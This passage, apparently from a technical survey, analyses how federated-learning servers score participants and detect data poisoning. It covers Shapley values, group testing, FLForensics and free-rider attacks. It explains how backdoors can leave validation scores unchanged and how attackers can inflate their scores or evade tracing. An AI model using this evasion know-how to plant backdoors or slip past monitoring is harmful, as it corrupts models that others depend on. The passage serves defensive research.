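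Jaramillo Velez and colleagues accept this in exchange for resistance to manipulation. They argue that a free rider can send noise instead of an update of zero, which is easy to detect. For detecting poisoners, however, it makes zero useless as a threshold. If the contributions add up to the round's total gain, as they do here, a participant who adds nothing receives $1 - 1/(n-1)^2$ of an equal share. That is three quarters with three participants and 98% with nine. To score below zero, a participant would have to do harm greater than $n-2$ times the round's total gain, or seven times with nine participants. The attacker in the one-number model scores +0.125 and each honest participant scores +0.208, so only the ranking still identifies the attacker.

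An attacker can also change that ranking. The sum for $i$ is the total of all reports minus $i$'s own, so the participant with the lowest report always ranks highest. If A reports 0 instead of the true 3, the sums for B and C fall by 3/4 each, to 1/4 and 1/2, while A's stays at 3/4. After rescaling to a total of 3, A scores 1.5, B 0.5 and C 1, so A moves from last place to first despite having contributed nothing.

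The paper calls the score manipulation-resistant because a participant's report does not enter its own sum, but this reasoning does not account for the rescaling. In a test on brain scans with six participants, one participant's report made up 27% to 31% of every other participant's score. The formula ranked that participant last, but would have ranked it first if it had reported zero.

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that participants could lower other people's scores, and suggest looking for anomalous reports or replacing the sum with a median. The median would remove most of the information. With nine participants, there would be at most three different scores, because leaving out any one of the four lowest reports gives one median, leaving out any one of the four highest gives another, and leaving out the middle report gives a third.

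In a 2021 article in the magazine *ERCIM News*, Pejó, Biczók and Ács propose another remedy, which uses cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to verify self-reported scores. A participant would commit to its update before the server publishes the sum, and later prove that it had computed its score from that update, without revealing the update. This would prevent participants from misreporting their scores, but not from designing updates that score well.

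### Agreement with the Shapley value

Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested the scores on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images, with participants who had uneven data and reported honestly. They compared the ranking from round 10 with that given by multi-round Shapley value, which averages Shapley values computed from the recombined updates of each round. The table gives the average rank correlation for CIFAR-10 over ten runs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

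| Participants | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.793 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| 9 | 0.684 | 0.904 | 0.904 |
| 12 | 0.601 | 0.892 | 0.892 |
| 15 | 0.431 | 0.868 | 0.862 |

Leave-one-out gets much worse as the number of participants grows, while the new scores stay at about 0.86 or above. On medical images with nine participants, leave-one-out reached 0.82 for skin lesions, 0.79 for brain scans and 0.55 for tissue samples, while the new scores reached between 0.89 and 0.95. On CIFAR-10, the researchers also computed Shapley values by retraining a model for every group of the nine participants. Leave-one-out had a correlation of 0.48 with these values, and the new scores had correlations of 0.83 and 0.84.

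Fair-Private and Everybody-Else agree so closely because they use the same information. With honest reports, $r(j)$ is the round's total gain minus $a(j)$, so both scores rank participants the same way unless the rescaling reverses one of the rankings. Their normalised values should also be identical, but the paper reports different distances from the Shapley values on CIFAR-10, 0.033 for Fair-Private and 0.077 for Everybody-Else. The printed formulas don't account for that difference.

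The scores were less accurate when participants had similar data. Between the most uneven and most even CIFAR-10 splits, the new scores' correlation with the reference fell from about 0.96 to 0.85, and leave-one-out's fell from 0.88 to 0.65. Similar participants are harder to rank, but mistakes between them also matter less for payment. All of these comparisons used honest participants, so they show how well a score measures usefulness but not how well it finds attackers.

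### One label-flipper among nine

In a separate test, Jaramillo Velez and colleagues used nine participants with similar data, including an attacker that trained on flipped labels. Over ten runs, Fair-Private and Everybody-Else gave the attacker the lowest score more often than leave-one-out did, and almost as often as the multi-round Shapley value did.

Ten runs are enough to tell a good method from a bad one, but too few to rank the good ones. Nine successes out of ten would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The task was also easy, because the eight honest participants had similar data and only the attacker's differed. The method also flags exactly one participant in every run, which is right only if there is exactly one attacker.

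The larger problem is that the paper's threat model assumes participants are selfish but not malicious. They train honestly because they want a good model, but may lie about scores to earn a larger reward, and they don't collude or register under several names. The label-flipper violates the assumption of honest training, and the paper describes no false score reports from it. Someone who deliberately corrupts their training data would presumably also lie about their score, which is easy under leave-one-out and Fair-Private and, by the calculation above, possible under Everybody-Else. The test therefore fits a participant with accidentally mislabelled data better than a deliberate attacker.

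### Reading quality from changing membership

*Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020) scores participants without needing reports from them. Many systems pick a random subset of participants for each round. The server knows who took part and can measure how much the new model improved on a small test set. Over many rounds, participants with bad data should appear more often in rounds where the model improves less.

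Three rules determine each participant's score. If a round improves the model more than the round before it, everyone in that round gets +1 and everyone in the previous round gets −1. If a round makes the model worse, everyone in it gets −1. Improvements normally shrink as training goes on, so the rules respond to departures from that pattern.

Suppose that four rounds change accuracy by +5, +1, +3 and −0.5 points, and the participants in each round are, in order, A and B, A and X, B and C, and C and X. Round 3 improves accuracy more than round 2 did, so B and C gain a point each while A and X lose one each. Round 4 lowers accuracy, so C and X lose a point each. X ends at −2, A at −1, C at 0 and B at +1. A lost its point only because it shared a round with X, and such errors should even out over many rounds.

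How well the scores expose an attacker depends on how often each participant is chosen. Pejó, Tótth and Biczók ran 100 rounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with an attacker who reversed the direction of its update. With five participants and two per round, each took part in about 40 rounds, and the attacker scored 23 to 27 points below the honest average. With 100 participants and ten per round, each took part in about ten rounds, and the gap shrank to between 1.4 and about 5 points. A participant who sent an update of zero was even harder to find. Among 25 participants, its score was between 0 and 6.6 points below the honest average, depending on the data and the network.

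A score of zero is not a reliable cutoff for detecting poisoned participants here either. Two of the three rules subtract points, and honest participants in the largest group averaged between −8 and −10.

Leave-one-out ranked participants by data quality more accurately than these rules did, especially in large groups, but it needs the individual updates. Quality Inference uses only what secure aggregation already exposes, which Pejó and colleagues call "a bug, rather than a feature". The rules let the server, or anyone else with the membership lists and the models, infer whose data are probably poor. The researchers therefore also explain how a system could stop the leak by including everyone in every round, hiding who took part, restricting access to the models or adding noise to them. Any of these measures would also disable or weaken the detector, which relies on changes in membership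 that don't occur when hospitals all train in every round.

### Testing overlapping groups

*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) creates the variation deliberately. It adapts group testing, in which a laboratory tests pooled samples from several people, so that one negative result clears everyone in the pool. It divides the participants into overlapping groups and runs secure aggregation within each group. The server then tests each group's model and works out which participants, if poisoned, would best explain the results.

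With five participants, one group might contain 1, 2 and 4, and another 2, 3 and 5. If only the first group fails, participants 2, 3 and 5 are cleared and the suspects are 1 and 4. If both fail, participant 2 could be solely responsible, or 1 and 3 could both be malicious. Testing more groups resolves more of these cases. Because the tests can contain errors, the server calculates the probability that each participant is malicious instead of eliminating suspects one by one.

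Near-identical attackers can't mask one another here, as they can under leave-one-out, provided that some groups contain none of them.

Group sums hide each update among fewer participants than a single sum over everyone would. If one group contained A, B and C and another contained only A and B, the server could subtract the second sum from the first to get C's update. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the protection equals that of secure aggregation with $r$ participants, where $r$ is the smallest number of participants whose updates appear in any combination of the group sums. In their main experiments, 15 participants formed eight groups of four and $r$ was 4, so each update was hidden among four instead of 15.

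The server tested the groups once, early in training, on 100 validation images. It clustered the group models by performance and by their weights, and treated the best-performing cluster as clean. This rule always treats at least one group as clean, even if every group contains an attacker. In that case, the server accepts the least damaged groups.

In one test on CIFAR-10, five of the 15 participants labelled horses as deer. Without a defence, the final model mistook 38.4% of horses for deer. One version of FedGT reduced this to 5.3%, close to the 3.7% that the researchers got by removing exactly the five attackers. Another version, which flags a fixed number of suspects based on an estimate of the number of attackers, reduced it only to 18.6%. A robust median that also works under secure aggregation reduced it to 25.2%.

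For this test, the server measured how many horses each group's model recognised rather than overall accuracy, because an attack on one class barely affects the average over ten classes. Xhemrishi and colleagues suggest monitoring every class to find the one under attack. This works when the attack targets a whole class, as it did here.

The successful version of FedGT also removed honest participants. Its overall accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 78.1% with no defence and 80.5% when only the attackers were removed. The loss was larger on skin lesions, where the data were uneven. With five attackers labelling melanomas as moles, FedGT cut the attack's success from 38.7% to 17.7%, but average accuracy across the classes fell from 60.3% to 54.9%. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that some honest participants had data so unusual that their updates harmed the model, and FedGT flagged them.

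### Combining the two methods

*Detect & Score* (Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó, 2025) applies the rules of Quality Inference to FedGT's groups. The server compares the groups within a round with each other and with groups from the rounds before and after. It changes the groups between rounds and adds up the scores, so the scoring no longer depends on a single test or on random membership.

The test of this combination used 15 participants over 20 rounds, with attackers who shifted every label by one class. The table gives F1 scores, which fall both when the method misses attackers and when it flags honest participants. Cosine similarity compares each participant's model with the aggregate, so it requires access to the individual models, which secure aggregation hides.

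| Data | Attackers | Combination | FedGT, many rounds | FedGT, best single round | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, even | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, even | 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 1 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | 5 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Skin lesions, uneven | 1 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Skin lesions, uneven | 5 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.89 |

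On even data, repeating the tests is enough to make FedGT nearly perfect. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, the simple point rules do much better than FedGT's probability calculation, and better than a method that sees every update. But their score of 0.72 with a single attacker still means many mistakes, since a run that finds the attacker and also accuses one honest participant scores 0.67. The scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.36.

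All of these runs included attackers, so they do not show how many participants the method would flag if everyone were honest.

The researchers also ranked participants whose labels contained different amounts of noise. On even data, leave-one-out recovered the order almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.996 against 0.944 for the combination. On uneven CIFAR-10 data, the combination did better, with 0.791 against 0.606 for leave-one-out. The combination bases each participant's score on many comparisons between groups, which may average out some of the noise in individual effects.

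Repeated testing weakens privacy further. FedGT's guarantee covers the sums from one round, but Xhemrishi and colleagues point out that a participant's model hardly changes between rounds near the end of training. If the groups change, two rounds with eight groups each give the server 16 group sums involving the same 15 participants, whose models are nearly constant. If enough of those sums are independent, the server could solve for every participant's model, at least approximately. The researchers leave open how to design groups that prevent this.

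### Shapley values on encrypted models

A server could avoid both self-reports and small groups by computing directly on the encrypted models. Homomorphic encryption allows a server to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Secure Shapley Value for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cao and Yoshikawa, 2023) uses it to combine the models of every possible group and measure each combination's accuracy, which gives a full Shapley value for each round.

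Scoring already takes a lot of computation, and encryption makes it much slower, because there are $2^n$ groups to test and testing even one encrypted model is slow. The basic protocol, HESV, encrypts both the models and the test data. The faster one, SecSV, splits the test data into two random-looking parts and gives each part to a different server, which avoids multiplying encrypted numbers by each other. When SecSV tests a combination of two models, it also skips the test examples that both models classify correctly, assuming the combination will too. SecSV ran 7.2 to 36.6 times as fast as HESV, with a limited loss of accuracy in the scores.

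The test data stay hidden only if the two servers never pool their parts. Even if they did, the models would stay encrypted, because only the participants hold the key. The main server also learns the accuracy of every group's model, including each participant's own model, which reveals more about data quality than Quality Inference does.

The protocol also relies on participants for part of the computation, because homomorphic encryption handles a network's nonlinear steps poorly. Participants decrypt the output of each layer, apply those steps and return the result. One participant also turns the final output into predicted labels. Zheng and colleagues assume that everyone follows the protocol. A poisoner who received the final output could return false labels and change the measured accuracy of any group they helped test.

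## Backdoors that leave the score unchanged

Like nearly every scorer described so far, a server that computes Shapley values on encrypted models measures accuracy on ordinary test data. If those data contain no inputs that trigger the backdoor, the harmful part of the attacker's update may leave the measured loss unchanged, in which case no score based on that loss can reveal it. The remedy is to measure the loss on an input that triggers the backdoor, but the server usually learns of such an input only after the deployed model has made a mistake.

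### A parameter the validation data do not test

Suppose the model in the one-number example has a second parameter. The first parameter starts at 1, and the loss on ordinary inputs is its square. The second starts at 0 and affects only pictures that show a certain sticker. The loss on those pictures is the square of the second parameter, so the model initially handles them perfectly. The validation data contain no pictures with the sticker.

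Three honest participants each send −0.4 for the first parameter and 0 for the second. The attacker sends −0.8 and +4. The average moves the first parameter to 0.5 and the second to 1, so the validation loss falls from 1 to 0.25 while the loss on stickered pictures rises from 0 to 1. The leave-one-out scores depend on which loss the server measures:

| Loss measured on | Attacker | Each honest participant |
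|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| Stickered pictures | −1 | +0.78 |

The attacker has the best score on ordinary pictures because it moved the first parameter further in the right direction than the others did. A rule that rejected everyone below zero would remove the three honest participants and keep the attacker. If the attacker had sent +400 or 0 for the second parameter, its score would still be +0.11. The performance $v(S)$ of every group would also be the same, so the add-one score and the Shapley value can't change either.

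Real networks don't have a separate parameter for stickers, but many changes to their parameters barely affect their outputs on ordinary data. To first order, an update changes the validation loss by its dot product with the gradient $g$. In a network with millions of parameters, $g$ is only one of millions of independent directions, and a small update orthogonal to it barely changes the average validation loss. Larger updates can still change the model's answers on ordinary inputs, so an attacker has to preserve normal performance while adding the backdoor.

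### One attacker in one round

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) provided early evidence that attackers can do this. In one experiment, 100 participants trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to classify cars as birds if they were green, had racing stripes, or were in front of a striped wall.

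Immediately after a single attacker took part in a single round, the model made the chosen mistake almost 100% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary images had not changed. The backdoor then faded gradually as honest training continued. For each backdoor, the researchers measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs, so the result is weak evidence of how well the backdoor would work on very different pictures of green cars.

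In a second experiment, about 83,000 Reddit users represented the owners of phones that train a word predictor. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a particular word, such as "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is". An attacker who controlled eight participants succeeded 50% of the time on average. Attackers who only altered their training data needed far more participants. The paper's introduction puts the number at 400, but its results put it at 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000. When the attacker added ten backdoors at once, each worked at least 90% of the time, and ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%.

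These attacks enlarged their updates a hundredfold to survive averaging. A limit on update length, like the one in the Covenant-72B run, would have shrunk those updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tested length limits combined with random noise. The backdoor still worked for some sentences when attackers made up at least 5% of a round's participants, and limits strict enough to stop it also made the model much less accurate.

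They also tested a defence close to the add-one score. The server measures the accuracy of each participant's model on ordinary data and rejects those with abnormally low accuracy. In word prediction, five attackers among a round's 100 participants could share the work of adding the backdoor, which kept the accuracy of their individual models normal. In image classification, honest participants could fail the check. The shared model was already 91% accurate, but over 100 rounds, 28 of the 100 participants submitted at least one model with 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. Their data were uneven and they trained with large steps, so a model could be useless alone and still contribute to a good average.

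A backdoor is also easier to hide when the inputs that trigger it are rare. The researchers found 30 green cars in CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images. A random validation set of 100 images, the size Fang and colleagues used for their rejection rules, would contain no green car about 95% of the time. A set of 10,000 would contain about five, and a model that got all five wrong would lose only 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) describes attackers who deliberately choose inputs unlikely to appear in validation data. A single attacker can succeed with such inputs even without altering its update directly.

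### How little ordinary accuracy changes

Later experiments measured both ordinary accuracy and attack success. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained models on five data sets with a fifth of the participants malicious. The table shows results under plain averaging for two of their three attacks. One adds a visible pattern or phrase to inputs, and the other uses unusual inputs that occur naturally.

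| Data | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, added pattern | Attack success | Accuracy, unusual inputs | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7% | 83.1% | 68.2% | 81.9% | 17.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.0% | 88.7% | 95.3% | 88.6% | 99.0% |
| MNIST | 96.0% | 95.8% | 95.0% | 95.3% | 99.0% |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 66.0% | 65.9% | 99.5% | 56.4% | 60.0% |
| ImageNet-Fruits | 51.7% | 49.4% | 88.1% | 51.4% | 28.3% |

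In the first row, 20 attackers together lowered accuracy by 0.6 points over the whole of training. That averages 0.03 points per attacker, or three images in 10,000, and the effect of one attacker in one round would be smaller still. Under the third attack, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 84.3%, slightly higher than without an attack, although the backdoor worked 95.6% of the time. On the tweets, however, the attack with unusual inputs lowered accuracy by almost ten points. That is probably too much to be chance, even with only 358 test tweets, so an ordinary score might have detected some of the damage.

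*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) presents SABLE, an attack whose triggers are natural features such as sunglasses instead of artificial pixel patches. The attack had a high success rate against five aggregation rules, including the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, while preserving accuracy on ordinary inputs. The paper cautions against claiming robustness from tests with artificial patches alone. Natural triggers could in principle be easier to catch with a validation score, because the validation data may already include correctly labelled images of people in sunglasses. But if those images make up 1% of the data, misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, and that drop is divided among the participants responsible.

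A Shapley filter based on average accuracy, like the one Otmani and colleagues built, can find a backdoor attacker only if the attacker's update also affects the model's answers to ordinary inputs. The same limit applies to Gauntlet's loss on random web text.

### Testing the input that went wrong

In the example with two parameters, measuring the loss on a stickered picture gave the attacker a score of −1. A server operator who has seen the model fail on such a picture can use that picture as validation data.

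*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to RONI, the spam-filter defence that tests training examples one at a time. This version, targeted RONI, starts from one input that the model misclassified, along with its correct label. The defender trains several classifiers on small random samples of the training data, chosen so that each classifier gets the input right. The defender then adds one suspect example to each sample, retrains, and discards the example if the share of classifiers that now get the input wrong exceeds a threshold. The process is repeated with lower thresholds to find less obvious cases.

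The tests used ordinary centralised training and StingRay, an attack that Suciu and colleagues designed to cause one specific mistake. Targeted RONI reversed 15% of the successful attacks on a malware detector, 40% on a system that predicts which software flaws hackers will exploit, and 20% on one that predicts data breaches. The original RONI reversed none of the attacks on the first two systems and did not finish in time on the third. But the exploit predictor cleaned with targeted RONI kept only about two thirds of its original performance. The researchers could not run either version on an image classifier because each threshold would have required training more than 50,000 networks.

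Targeted RONI missed most attacks because no single example caused the mistake. Attacks on the malware detector used 77 examples on average, each of which moved the classifier slightly towards the wrong answer. Testing one example at a time can also miss the reverse case, masking, in which any one attacker can do the full damage. Counting wrong answers makes the problem worse, since a small shift that leaves the answer unchanged counts as no effect. The loss would reflect that shift, and adding up the loss changes over many rounds would make it easier to see.

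### Tracing participants from one mistake

In FLForensics, a method by Jia and colleagues, the server stores the shared model and every participant's update at regular intervals during training, by default every tenth round. When someone later reports an input $x$ that the deployed model has wrongly labelled $y$, the server works out which participants pushed the model towards that answer.

It measures the loss $\ell$ on $x$ as if $y$ were the correct label. A fall in this loss means that the model has become more likely to make the mistake. In round $t$, the model is $w_t$, participant $i$ sends update $g_t^{(i)}$, and the server's learning rate is $\alpha_t$. If the server applied only that update, the loss would change by approximately the gradient times the step. The influence score adds up these changes over the stored rounds in which the participant took part, with the sign reversed:

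$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \alpha_t \, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t) \cdot g_t^{(i)}$$

Each term is a first-order add-one score on a single input, except that a high score is suspicious because the loss is lower when the model gives the wrong answer. As with other add-one scores, near-identical attackers can't mask one another. The score takes little computation because the server needs only one gradient per stored round and one dot product per update, and never has to build or test a model for a group of participants. In the experiments, Jia and colleagues also rescaled all updates to the same length, so that nobody's score was high merely because their updates were large.

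### Honest participants who favour the same label

The influence score alone would flag some honest participants as attackers. Suppose the attacker wants pictures with a sticker classified as birds, and one honest participant has mostly pictures of birds. Training on them makes the model more likely to classify any picture as a bird, including one with a sticker, so this participant unknowingly pushes the model towards the mistake the attacker wants.

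FLForensics separates the two with a second input, $x'$, that has nothing to do with the attack. It can be a real picture of a bird or random pixels. The server calculates a second score, $s'_i$, with the same formula and the same label, "bird". An honest participant with many bird pictures should score high on both inputs, and an attacker only on the first.

In a simplified example, an update can make the model more likely to answer "bird" either in general or only when the sticker is present. The general tendency affects both scores, while the response to the sticker affects only $s$.

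| Participant | Effect on "bird" in general | Effect on "bird" with sticker | $s$ | $s'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 0 | +3 | 3 | 0 |
| Honest, many birds | +3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Honest, few birds | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The server divides $s$ and $s'$ by their respective ranges so that both count equally, then plots each participant as a point with these coordinates. It groups the points with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense regions, does not need the number of clusters in advance, and can label isolated points as outliers. The server treats clusters with a positive average $s$ as suspects. In the example, these are the attackers and the honest participants with many birds.

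For each suspect cluster, the server divides the total of $s'$ by the total of $s$. It also calculates this ratio for all suspect clusters combined and uses that as the threshold. It labels a cluster malicious if the cluster's ratio is at or below the threshold. If there are as many attackers as bird owners, the threshold is (0 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.5. The attackers' ratio is 0 and the bird owners' is 1, so the server labels only the attackers malicious.

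This threshold adapts to the data, but it also makes the method flag someone as an attacker whenever there is a suspect cluster, even if nobody attacked. The combined ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one suspect cluster must lie at or below it. Jia and colleagues do not discuss this consequence.

The treatment of outliers also looks unsafe, because the server compares an outlier's own ratio with the threshold without first checking that $s$ is positive. An honest outlier with $s = -1$ and $s' = +2$ has a ratio of −2 and would count as malicious, although its updates worked against the mistake.

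Jia and colleagues prove that attackers score at least as high on $s$ as honest participants who have few examples of the target label, and that the gap $s' - s$ is no larger for attackers than for honest participants. The proofs assume that the loss changes linearly near the current model. They also rely on a definition of an attack in which, in every stored round, an attacker's update contributes at least as much to the mistake as any honest update. That definition already contains most of the conclusion, so the experiments are stronger evidence, especially those in which attackers attack in only some rounds.

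### Detection and false accusations

The main tests of FLForensics had 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, except on ImageNet-Fruits, where 8 of 40 were malicious. The participants' data were uneven, and the second input was random. Across 15 combinations of five data sets and three attacks, FLForensics classified every participant correctly in 11. It found all the attackers in 13 and accused no honest participant in 12. At worst, it missed 2 of 20 attackers in one combination and accused 3 of 80 honest participants in another.

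Without the second input, the method accused 10% to 16% of honest participants in 13 of the 15 combinations. On CIFAR-10 with an added pattern, it accused ten of the 80 honest participants, but none when the server used both inputs. In the same setting, FLDetector, which looks during training for participants whose updates are inconsistent from round to round, accused 43 of the 80 and missed 17 of the 20 attackers.

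FLForensics also identified most attackers when more participants were malicious or the data were more uneven. It missed 5% of attackers when they made up 40% of participants, and 15% in the most uneven split, with no false accusations in either case. Storing only ten rounds instead of 150 led to three false accusations.

Jia and colleagues then tested attackers who changed their behaviour in ways that might evade the method. These results are for CIFAR-10 with an added pattern:

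| Attackers' behaviour | Attack success | Attackers missed | Honest participants accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in every round | 68.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack in every fifth round | 73.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack in every tenth round | 11.6% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Attack in a random half of rounds | 54.5% | 10% | 1.3% |
| Attack in a random fifth of rounds | 20.0% | 35% | 1.3% |
| Put the pattern in random places | 10.2% | 30% | 0% |
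| Use a very small pattern | 0.1% | 100% | 12.5% |

They conclude that attackers face a dilemma, because evading the method weakens the attack. The table broadly supports this, but even a weak attack can matter, depending on what the model is used for. Attackers who were active in a random fifth of rounds succeeded one time in five, and seven of the 20 escaped detection.

In the last row, where the pattern was so small that the attack failed, FLForensics missed all 20 attackers and wrongly flagged ten honest participants as attackers. The experiment divided participants into groups of about ten, and each group had many images of one class, so the ten it flagged were probably the group with many images of the target class.

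The tests don't cover the attack Bagdasaryan and colleagues demonstrated, in which one attacker sends a single greatly enlarged update. Jia and colleagues tried enlarged updates, but only from attackers who were active throughout training and made up at least 10% of participants. They argue that smaller groups are ineffective, but the 2018 results from Bagdasaryan and colleagues contradict this for enlarged updates under plain averaging. A server that stores only every tenth round would have a 90% chance of missing the malicious update. Because the experiments set the minimum cluster size to seven, a lone attacker also could not form its own cluster.

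### What a trace requires

FLForensics starts only after someone notices that the model has made a harmful mistake. It can't undo the effects the mistake has already had, but it can help repair the model. In the CIFAR-10 test in which it missed two attackers, retraining without the participants it flagged reduced attack success from 17.4% to 5.6% and raised accuracy from 81.9% to 82.8%.

The server must also keep individual updates, which secure aggregation would prevent it from seeing. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that storing updates adds a privacy risk if someone breaks into the server after training. The storage needed is modest for small models, at 15 GB for CIFAR-10, but it grows in proportion to model size. The same schedule would need about 600 GB for a model with 10 million parameters, the size of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor.

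Finally, the reported input has to be a real attack input. A model that is 83% accurate makes many ordinary mistakes, and tracing one of those could lead to false accusations. Jia and colleagues therefore propose that the server first compare $s'$ and $s$ in each suspect cluster. If their ratio is between 0.2 and 5 in every one, the server treats the mistake as ordinary and stops. In a test on 50 mistakes of each kind, the check correctly identified 96% of the attack inputs and 98% of the ordinary mistakes.

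Those rates may not be good enough if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 reported mistakes come from a backdoor. The check would pass 96 of them, along with 198 ordinary mistakes, so about two thirds of the traces would start from an ordinary mistake. Each of those traces would flag a participant because of how the method sets its threshold. The estimate is rough because the 2% error rate comes from one wrong answer in 50.

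The method does not work for untargeted poisoning, where the attacker has no particular input in mind and $x$ is no more connected to the attack than $x'$. A server would still need an ordinary validation score to detect such attacks. Jia and colleagues also leave open what happens when someone designs the misclassified input that the server receives. A dishonest participant might be able to report a picture that directs suspicion at others.

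## Participants who raise their own score

Some participants want a high score because it can bring money, a better copy of the model or more influence over it, whereas a backdoor attacker needs a score that looks normal. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, introduced the case of a participant with no data who makes up updates to collect such rewards. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, proved that training with free-riders can still converge to the model the honest participants would have reached.

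The simplest free-rider returns the server's model unchanged, which is an update of zero. This update usually gets a negative leave-one-out score when the server recomputes the average, so a free-rider who wants a good score has to send a different one.

### Following the group

Participants receive the shared model each round, so they can estimate how it will change next. An update close to that change scores well, whatever data its sender holds. ACE, an attack that Xu and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2024, exploits this. The attacker predicts the next change in the shared model and submits the prediction as its own update. On CIFAR-10, this took 0.004 seconds per round, compared with 1.10 seconds for honest training.

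In the ideal case, the attacker's forecast exactly equals the average of everyone else's updates. The overall average is then the same with or without the attacker, so the attacker's leave-one-out score is exactly zero. With uneven data, many honest participants score below that. If the server instead subtracts the attacker's share without recomputing the average, the attacker gets an equal share of the round's gain, to first order.

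### From last place to first

Xu and colleagues tested the attack with ten participants over 60 rounds on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. They divided the images among participants evenly, unevenly by amount, or unevenly by number of classes. By default, the attacker was the participant who ranked last when everyone trained honestly.

They used five scoring methods. Leave-one-out and the federated Shapley value measured loss on validation data. CFFL measured the validation accuracy of each participant's own model. GDR and RFFL compared the direction of each update with that of the aggregate. The server held back a fifth of the training images for validation (10,000 for CIFAR-10), so a shortage of validation data can't explain the results.

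The table shows the attacker's share of the total score on CIFAR-10. An equal share would be 10%.

| Scoring method | Data | Share when honest | Share with ACE | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | even | 9.2% | 15.1% | 1st |
| Shapley value | uneven amounts | −2.4% | 13.7% | 2nd |
| Shapley value | uneven classes | −39.2% | 11.9% | 5th |
| Leave-one-out | even | 5.1% | 23.1% | 1st |
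| Leave-one-out | uneven amounts | −13.6% | 17.4% | 2nd |
| Own model's accuracy (CFFL) | uneven classes | 7.9% | 11.5% | 2nd |
| Similarity to aggregate (RFFL) | uneven amounts | 4.5% | 19.6% | 1st |

On Tiny-ImageNet with uneven classes, the attacker also rose from last to second under CFFL. The simpler tricks that Xu and colleagues tried, such as enlarging an honest update, all left it in last place there.

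A defence that rejects participants who score below zero would have removed the participant in the third row while it trained honestly and kept it once it switched to forecasting.

Leave-one-out shares need careful interpretation because the scores nearly cancel out, and dividing by their small total inflates them. In a variant where only half the participants took part in each round, the attacker's honest share with uneven classes was −208%. With ACE it was −7%, close to the zero predicted in the ideal case, which ranked the attacker fifth. Five honest participants scored even lower, so at least six of the ten had negative scores.

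### What a participant can change in its own score

A leave-one-out score based on validation loss compares the model without participant $i$'s update to the model with everyone's. Within a round, the participant cannot affect the first model, so it can raise its score only by lowering the loss of the second, which the server is about to adopt. An update therefore scores lower than an honest one if it makes this second model worse on the validation data. The same is true of an add-one score, except that the second model contains only $i$'s update.

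This agrees with *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025), which found in its own attacks on marginal scores that an attacker who inflated its score often reduced the shared model's loss. The paper remarks that this makes it less clear what counts as an attack. It also found that a well-informed attacker could lower an honest participant's score, which is possible because the attacker's update is in both of the models used to compute that score.

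The Shapley value gives a weaker guarantee, because it also counts an update's effect in groups the server never uses. Suppose the one-number model is at 1 and an honest participant sends −1.5. If a second participant sends −0.5, the average is −1, the model lands on the ideal value of 0, and the second participant's Shapley value is 0.50. If it sends −1 instead, the model overshoots to −0.25 and the loss rises to 0.06, but its Shapley value rises to 0.59. This happens because an update of −1 would reach the ideal value if applied alone, and the Shapley value counts that case even though the server averages both participants' updates. Either update from the second participant still improves the model, so sending −1 distorts the credit but is far from successful poisoning.

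Similarity scores such as RFFL's have no such link to the loss.

### A helpful update from a participant who adds nothing

ACE did little harm to the models' accuracy. Xu and colleagues state that final accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of the best result in every setting, but their figures show three exceptions among the 45 settings, all on evenly divided CIFAR-10. The largest gap was under CFFL, where the model trained with ACE reached 70.4% and the best other run reached 73.1%. The ACE model was 1.4 points less accurate than the one trained honestly in the same setting.

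With uneven classes, the attack raised accuracy on all three data sets under every scoring method except RFFL, where accuracy fell by less than half a point. On MNIST under leave-one-out scoring, for example, it rose from 89.89% to 91.27%. Xu and colleagues explain that the forecast replaced an update trained on poor data with one that reflected better data held by other participants.

So the score may well have been correct for the update. The forecast was more useful to the model than the participant's honest work, and a score that measures usefulness should reflect that. But it was a poor measure of the participant, because the information in the forecast came from the other nine, who had already supplied it in earlier rounds. If everyone forecast instead of training, the model would learn nothing new. Xu and colleagues report no run without the participant, which would show how much of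 the gain came from the forecast and how much from the absence of the original update.

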